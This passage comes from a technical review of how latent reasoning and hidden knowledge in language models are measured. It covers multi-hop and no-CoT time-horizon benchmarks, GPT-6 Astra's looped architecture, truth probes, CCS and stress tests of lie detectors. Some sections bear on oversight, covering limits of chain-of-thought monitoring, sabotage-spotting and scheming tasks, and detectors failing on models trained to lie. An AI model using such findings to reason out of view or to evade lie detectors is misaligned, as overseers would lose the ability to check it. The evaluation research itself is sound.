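Three related tests help locate the difficulty. In the first, models had to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. In the second, they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%, even though naming an element from its number is easy on its own. In the third, the prompt included tables with the facts needed for each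 hop. When the prompt also repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

Opus 4.5 can therefore retrieve two facts at once, and it can follow a chain of several steps if the prompt contains the facts. But it has difficulty working something out and then recalling a fact about the result. We would expect this if models look up most facts in their lower layers, as Zhang and colleagues suggested to explain why small models fail. By the time the model has worked out that the number is 86, the computation may already be past the layers that could retrieve "radon".

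### Measuring latent reasoning in minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, covers a broader range of tasks than two-hop questions. It tests 14 models on questions from 43 benchmarks, making them answer without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"), and compares each model's success with the time people need for the same questions.

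The 50% time horizon is the human time at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve of the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^a)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They had measured human times for some benchmarks, but for others they relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

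In June 2026, Ward and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.5, then one of the strongest models, had a horizon of about three minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

A person may need three minutes to work out something that GPT-5.5 remembers, so these figures don't mean that the model does three minutes' worth of human thinking before its first word. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. As a second measure of difficulty, they counted the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. By this measure GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, but o3-mini may also need many tokens to derive something that GPT-5.5 has memorised.

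### GPT-6 Astra

Progress soon outpaced the forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. At the doubling rate Ward and colleagues found, that increase would have taken about three years. The institute cautioned that contamination might have inflated the 30.9-minute figure.

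*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a second estimate of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, based on running Astra on most of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues had used. This agrees with the institute's figure, but it depends heavily on assumed results. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. When they varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of the tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

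Even if the 18.7-minute estimate is right, it is a poor guide to which tasks Astra can do. The fitted curve is so shallow (a is about 0.55) that it predicts 80% success on tasks that take people 1.5 minutes and 20% on tasks that take them almost four hours. Among the benchmarks where a separate horizon made sense, horizons ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from another model's actions.

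The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret because they need no imaginary tasks or estimated human times:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chained look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The testers used a different prompt for Astra, which may account for a little of the difference. Astra's largest gains came mostly on tasks that require several steps in sequence, and it made no errors on chains of up to ten look-ups. Better memory for facts would not obviously produce this pattern. Filler tokens still helped on some tasks, and 500 of them added about 12 points in competition mathematics. But on one set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

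### Testing the contamination hypothesis with new questions

This sudden improvement made Subramani suspect that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. If it had, Astra should do well on those problems but have no special advantage on new questions. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 prompts, mostly new multi-hop questions, and gave each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, collecting 540 replies from each model. No reply used any reasoning tokens.

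One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one whose name is on the international airport of a certain capital city. Subramani varied how much work it took to identify the city:

| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
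| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra is very unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Subramani had just made up the questions. It also doesn't seem to have used the most obvious shortcut, which was to skip the river and go straight to the inventor. That could work because few capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But a longer description of the city should have made little difference to a model using this shortcut, and Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20%. We would expect this fall if Astra was following the steps and each extra one gave it another chance to go wrong, although longer questions could also be harder for other reasons.

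Subramani no longer strongly suspects contamination. That is reasonable when the question is whether Astra has a new ability, because contamination can't explain its results on new questions. But contamination could still have raised the 30.9-minute figure, since Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems even if it is much better at latent reasoning. Checking this would require new competition problems of similar difficulty.

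The number of replies also makes the test look larger than it is. Fifty replies to one question give a good estimate of how often Astra answers that question correctly (the 95% Wilson interval for 70% is 56% to 81%), but they give very little information about how it would do on other questions. Several of the 24 prompts are variants of one another, so there are fewer than 24 independent questions.

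A single question can also be misleadingly easy or hard. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, but it scored 36% on the set of similar questions described earlier.

Subramani describes the study as unsystematic and puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Hand-picked prompts can't establish such a limit, especially as nobody knows how many of the hops Astra performs. They do show a large gap between the two models on some new questions. Sol is a useful comparison because it should also have done well on any question that could be answered by an easy guess. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, though both scored zero on one that asked them to decode a message.

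### Did a change of architecture help?

A model can do more steps before it answers if it has more layers or if it runs the same layers more than once, which is called a looped or recurrent-depth design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design, and that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited how far it goes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

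Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that looping adds hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. That is true if the larger model has more layers, but it may instead have wider ones, with more activations per token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a rough formula for the number of operations that an ordinary model must carry out in sequence before it writes a token:

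depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 activations per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the activations per token raises this only to 5,400, while running all the layers twice raises it to 10,320. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years, so even doubling it would be a big change.

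Subramani suggests that looping may also matter because it gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which running the layers twice made small models much better at two-hop questions.

This is still a hypothesis about Astra. Redwood Research says the cause of the change is unclear, though public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important part of it. To test this, OpenAI could train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare them on new questions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text before any further training, improves it too. Astra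 may therefore have benefited from both its architecture and general improvement.

### Why real and invented facts give different results

These successes are hard to reconcile with the experiment by Balesni and colleagues in which models failed completely to join facts about invented spouses. The newer models' larger size or better design can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was used in both kinds of test. It was at chance on the invented spouses but answered 84.5% of the questions with a country as the bridge entity. Fine-tuning may have changed the model somewhat, but not its size or number of layers.

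Leftover shortcuts are also unlikely to explain such a large gap. Yang and colleagues removed the pairs they could find and the answers a model could guess, and the country score was still above 80%. Shortcuts could still have raised that score somewhat, and perhaps raised scores more on datasets that weren't searched for pairs. But they would have to account for almost all of GPT-4o's successes on countries to explain the gap between those results and its results on invented spouses.

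How models learn the facts is a better explanation. Shi's models did much better on two-hop questions about facts from pretraining than on the same questions about newly changed facts. But GPT-4o scored 5.7% on questions with a year as the bridge entity, which shows that pretraining alone isn't enough. A model may also need to have been trained on the fact in contexts that required using it as a second step. Such contexts are probably common for facts about countries and rare for facts about years.

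Scale and architecture matter more for the change over time. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the same questions about real facts, so a switch from invented facts to real ones can't explain the rise from 9.7% to 60% on two-hop questions. Size alone seems to do little. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o beat its smaller version by only 6.7 percentage points on questions whose single facts both models knew, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat its smaller version by 2.4. Better training data, more training and new designs could all have contributed to the later gains, but developers publish too little about their models to separate these effects.

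The most useful next experiment would be to fine-tune a model like Astra on the invented spouses. If it still couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born, the main cause would be how fine-tuning stores facts. If it could, the earlier failures would be due more to the limits of older models, and evaluators could no longer assume that a model will fail to combine newly learned facts.

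## Classifiers trained on a model's internal states

Even when a model scores at chance on the biology test, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) may detect information about the right answers.

### Building a probe

Azaria and Mitchell built a well-known probe for truth. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, about half true and half false, including "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this work on LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They recorded the model's activations for a token near the end of each statement, because the model computes activations for earlier tokens without access to the rest. They then trained each probe to estimate from these activations the probability that the statement is true.

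A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 4,096 statements perfectly, even a random one, so it must be tested on statements it was not trained on. Those statements must also be about new facts, because the probe could have learned during training that Tripoli is in Libya. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

Levinstein and Herrmann used small neural networks as probes and added a seventh topic, capitals. At the model's last layer, accuracy on held-out topics ranged from 72% (animals and companies) to 97% (capitals). The capitals score is high partly because those statements overlap with the ones about cities. They also kept the best of ten probes each time, which inflates all the scores slightly, but even the lowest score is well above chance, which was about 50%.

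### Model, text or probe?

A probe's score needs the same scrutiny as a model's. The score may reflect something the model has worked out, but it may also reflect an obvious cue in the text or facts the probe learned in its own training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

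| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence. All three probes read the same activations, so the large network's weaker evidence doesn't mean that the information is missing.

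*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so a probe that only memorises each word's label does best. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes, but it does not measure how much information the activations contain.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds that it is unclear how to extend these control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as truth. Researchers have to work out what else a probe could use and design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will produce the right answer when researchers copy it into another run of the model.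 States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the text, researchers can train another classifier on the text alone. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B's activations from before it wrote anything to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem. They compared their probe with BERT, a smaller language model trained to make the same prediction from the prompt's text. Llama solved half the problems in each set, so chance accuracy was 50%.

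| Problems | BERT, text only | Probe on Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% |

On the Olympiad problems, the probe scored 26 points above chance, and BERT scored 19 points above chance without any access to Llama. On the school exercises, the probe beat BERT by only 2.9 points across 1,000 test problems, which could well be luck.

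Afzal and colleagues conclude that Llama's activations contain information about its intermediate calculations. The comparison with BERT does not establish this, because Llama is also much better at reading mathematics, so its activations may just give a better estimate of how hard the problem is. A fairer comparison would use a probe that predicts Llama's success from the activations of another model of similar ability, as in the tests of whether models can predict their own answers.

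Some of a probe's accuracy may not depend on what the model learned. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a lot of information from networks with random weights. A probe on a trained model should therefore have to beat the same probe on an untrained copy.

### Decodable but not used

Belinkov warns that even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and nothing in that process depends on how the model produces its answers.

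Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property of the sentences never varied. The property could not help with the task, so the models did not need to learn it, but probes could still predict it from the models' activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they contradict his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when buying shares. A probe's output may relate to a model's "beliefs" in the same way.

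### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models know more facts than their outputs show. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let A be the set of right answers to a question q, W the set of plausible wrong answers, and S a way of scoring answers. Then

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

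where each pair takes one answer a from A and one answer w from W. K is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. To measure knowledge of a fact in full, one would average K over different wordings of the question, but the study used one wording of each.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives three scores for each of five candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B: the probability that the model generates the answer, the probability that it outputs "correct" when prompted to check the answer, and a probe's score.

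| Answer | Probability of giving it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. The probability of giving the answer ranks two of them correctly, "Volvo" with "BMW Group" and "Volvo" with "BMW engines", so K = 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The checking score ranks three correctly and ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct, so K = 3/6 = 0.5. The probe ranks all six correctly, so K = 1.

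K depends only on the order of the answers. The probe gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, so as a true-or-false classifier it would have labeled them all false. A random order would put both right answers at the top one time in ten.

K compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise it by recognizing which questions are easy, as it could with a single AUC across all questions. A high K also requires more than uncertainty, because a model might have some internal sign that "BMW" is doubtful without having any information that favors Volvo.

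### Answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from the model. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer did not come up, so they added it by hand. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked the answers, and its marking was more than 99% accurate when checked against human marking.

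They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than questions the model can answer from questions it can't. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test.

The probe had a higher average K than any of the output-based scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. Since K can't exceed 1, a 57% gap requires an output-based K below about 0.64, so on at least one kind of question Gemma's outputs ranked answers at best a little better than random scores would.

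The gap is the evidence for hidden knowledge, meaning information about right answers that can be read better from activations than from output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues measured it against the best output-based score, which always came from asking the model to check the answer. This matters because scoring answers by the model's probability of giving them was at a disadvantage, since the wrong candidates were ones the model tended to give and many of the right ones had never come up. However, they tried only three output-based scores. A better checking prompt might narrow the gap, and so might a classifier trained on the output logits, which often hold the same information.

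For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one when it was added to the sampled answers. The figure drops to 7.2% of all questions if the model must also give the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases, at least for the questions about spouses, which had an average of about 200 different wrong answers each.

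A subtler possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that the probe learned to prefer neatly written names to odd ones. In training, the right answers were the model's most natural replies, while the wrong ones were sampled with a lot of added randomness. At test time, the answers added by hand came from a database and were also neatly written. One could check this by adding other people's spouses from the same database as wrong answers and seeing whether the right answer still ranks first.

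So far, hidden knowledge has had little practical value. Using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among those 1,000.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements can only learn what people already know how to label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in activations without any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to make one text and "No" to make another, and trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

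loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when at least one of them is near 0, so it stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias toward one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if CCS had found what the model knows and not just what it was about to output.

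Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no feature can achieve as low a loss as a probe for truth. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of (h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, the lowest possible.

This proves only that such probes exist, and training might still favor probes that track truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and used CCS to classify the reviews as positive or negative. On the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy fell to chance, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead included the opinion of an expert called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than whether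 the review was positive.

The activations still contained information about the reviews themselves, but it was less prominent. CCS seems to find the most prominent feature, which was often the right answer in the original experiments. Its success there is evidence that the models represented the answers, but a CCS probe on new data could be tracking something else.

### Truth or something close to it

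Training on labels prevents a probe from learning to detect "Banana" instead of truth, but the probe can still learn a feature that usually accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained on labelled data on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 83% to 41%, which is below chance. They then added the original, un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53% to 60%, depending on the layer.

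The probes may have partly learned whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do whether or not the sentence contains "not". CCS did no better on statements paired with their negations, scoring 50–57%. At two of the three layers examined, it had mostly learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

More varied training data can rule out some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it can't rule out all of them. People can only label statements whose truth is settled, and such statements are usually also widely believed, easy to check and found in textbooks. A probe that detects whether most people believe a statement would do very well on them, but would also classify "bats are blind" as true.

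### Do truth probes transfer?

If a probe has found a general representation of truth, it should also work on kinds of statements that were not in its training data. Two papers reached opposite conclusions about whether probes generalize this way. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on short question-answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes failed on tasks very different from those in their training data, and that probes for different tasks relied on largely different activations.

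A probe's accuracy depends partly on the layer and the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of 32 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But when the statements contained "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. The early layers apparently represent whether the city and the country match, and later layers account for "not".

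This can't fully explain the 2023 failure on negated statements, because Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers (52, 56 and 60 of 60). They also used an older model and a more flexible kind of probe, either of which could matter. Poulis and colleagues found that, even in good layers, transfer got much worse when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany.

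Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of domains on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The same probes did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, or when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement.

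Training the model further as a chat assistant seems to have contributed to the first failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected this false agreement with an AUC of 0.74 in the original model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it. They are right that a general direction could exist even when probes fail to transfer. But a joint probe's success is weaker evidence than transfer, because the probe was trained on every domain in the test. Suppose one activation marks true statements about geography, another marks honest answers to a pushy user, and each is zero in the other domain. A probe that adds them will work in both domains, even if the model has no common representation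 of truth. Success on a domain left out of the joint training would be more convincing.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published lie-detection probes on 8,916 responses they collected from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to distinguish right from wrong answers given by the same character. This test is more informative because a probe can't pass it just by detecting that the model is playing a role.

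*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to lie, which were chosen because their chains of thought revealed their actual beliefs. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models had been chosen this way. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

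These failures weaken the evidence for hidden knowledge less, because Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four kinds of question. The probe only had to find something that distinguishes the right spouse or author from the wrong ones, not truth in general. Their result therefore doesn't show that the probe would work on biology questions, and anyone using a probe on our 500-question test would first have to train and check it on other biology facts.

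## Where information is lost between internal state and answer

If a probe recovers the right answer from a model's activations but the model still gives the wrong one, the information was lost somewhere between those activations and the word it outputs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for that point in a small model whose answers contained no information.

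### A model that always answers YES

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, received lists of premises and had to answer, with the single word YES or NO, whether a given conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were invalid because of a small edit, which usually reversed the meaning of a statement. A few edits swapped two things instead, so the invalid conclusion had the same words as the valid one in a different order.

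The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, so it scored exactly 50%. Listing the two options in the other order made no difference.

The items came from 30 patterns of proof, each written out on 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained linear probes on 29 patterns and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. The probes had an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the items correctly.

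A classifier that measured how many words the premises and conclusion shared had an AUC of only 0.759. But an invalid conclusion may also sound odd regardless of the premises. When the researchers removed the premises from the model's input, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, so much of the signal had nothing to do with logic. The best evidence that the model had checked the logic comes from edits that swapped who did what, because the edited sentence still sounded natural and used the same words. On these items, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

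### The right order on the wrong side of zero

When the model must choose between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the margin between their logits, m = z_YES − z_NO. It answers YES if m is above zero and NO if m is below. The margin had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the model's output scores. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the model answered YES every time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the threshold offset.

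Six made-up items show how a good ranking can produce useless answers:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.93 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | 0.97 | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | 0.47 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.2 | YES | 0.27 | YES |
| Valid | 3.0 | YES | 0.07 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.43 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.0 | YES | −0.93 | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid–invalid pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The model still answers YES every time and gets three out of six right. Subtracting 2.93 from every margin doesn't change their order, but it moves two invalid conclusions below zero, so five of the six answers are right.

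Villuri and colleagues found the value 2.93 for the real model. When they fitted it on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the one left out, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled items, though the researchers had to know that half the conclusions were valid. The correction also depends on the prompt. When they fitted it on one wording and used it on another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two wordings had similar offsets, but only 63–75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

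A margin of 2.93 means that YES is about 19 times as likely as NO. Software that samples words according to these probabilities will answer NO about 5% of the time, while software that always picks the most likely word will never do so. A tester who can't see the logits could therefore estimate the ranking by sampling answers to each question several hundred times and counting the NOs.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, almost the same as subtracting a fitted threshold from the margins. The examples mostly moved the margins toward zero rather than teaching the model logic. On the 1,120 items in this comparison, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.893. This was not a pure shift, because the examples also reordered the items somewhat (the rank correlation between old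 and new margins was 0.79). Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what the fitted threshold achieved, so the written steps probably added useful computation.

To see how general this was, the researchers tested five models with different wordings, answer words and option orders. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the model ranked the items. Some link between offset and accuracy follows from arithmetic. Accuracy could also have varied because some prompts made the ranking worse, but the ranking varied much less than accuracy did.

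Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before developers trained it to be agreeable, so that training can't be the original source of the offset.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports the same habit in the same model on questions about words like "probably" and "might". The model was right about 94% of the time when the answer was Yes and 10% when it was No, so its overall accuracy of 54.8% could be mistaken for a slight ability. The paper recommends reporting the lower of the two accuracies, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and 50% for one that flips a coin. Only nine of the 29 models tested scored above 50%. This measure doesn't require access to logits, but it doesn't show whether a low-scoring model ranks the items well.

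### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

A model at chance may have lost the information at different points, or may never have had it. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Case | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
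| Absent | Low | About as low | Neither |

"Concealed" here describes where the information is and doesn't imply any intention to hide it. "Absent" is a strong word for a negative result from linear probes, and the researchers sometimes use the safer term "undetected" instead.

On the logic items, Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated, but changing the threshold cannot recover the probe's 0.076 lead over the margin.

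A maze task was designed to check that the method doesn't find hidden information everywhere. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model must judge whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position was the true end of another path of the same length, so the position alone could not reveal the answer. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

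Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had an AUC of 0.581. The researchers classed the information as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. A larger model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 52.5% on the maze task, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

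The longer paths produced a small signal. With 1,600 items, an AUC of 0.581 is more than five standard errors above chance if the items are independent. The probe also outperformed the margin by 0.043, more than the 0.010 lead that the same researchers treat as a small but real gap in a larger model. The three cases are therefore best understood as regions on a scale. The shorter paths come closest to concealment in this study, though even there the probe was far from reliable.

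On the logic items, the gap between probe and margin almost disappeared in larger models:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in free replies because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Someone who looked only at the free replies would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

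The probe still got 52 of the 4B model's 82 wrong answers right. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must also have got wrong about 30 items that the model answered correctly.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides a better candidate for concealment. On a task with about 50 possible answers, a probe on the last layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. This would count as concealment in the sense used here only if the right answer's logit was also no higher than average on those trials. If the right answer usually had the second-highest logit, much of the information had reached the output.

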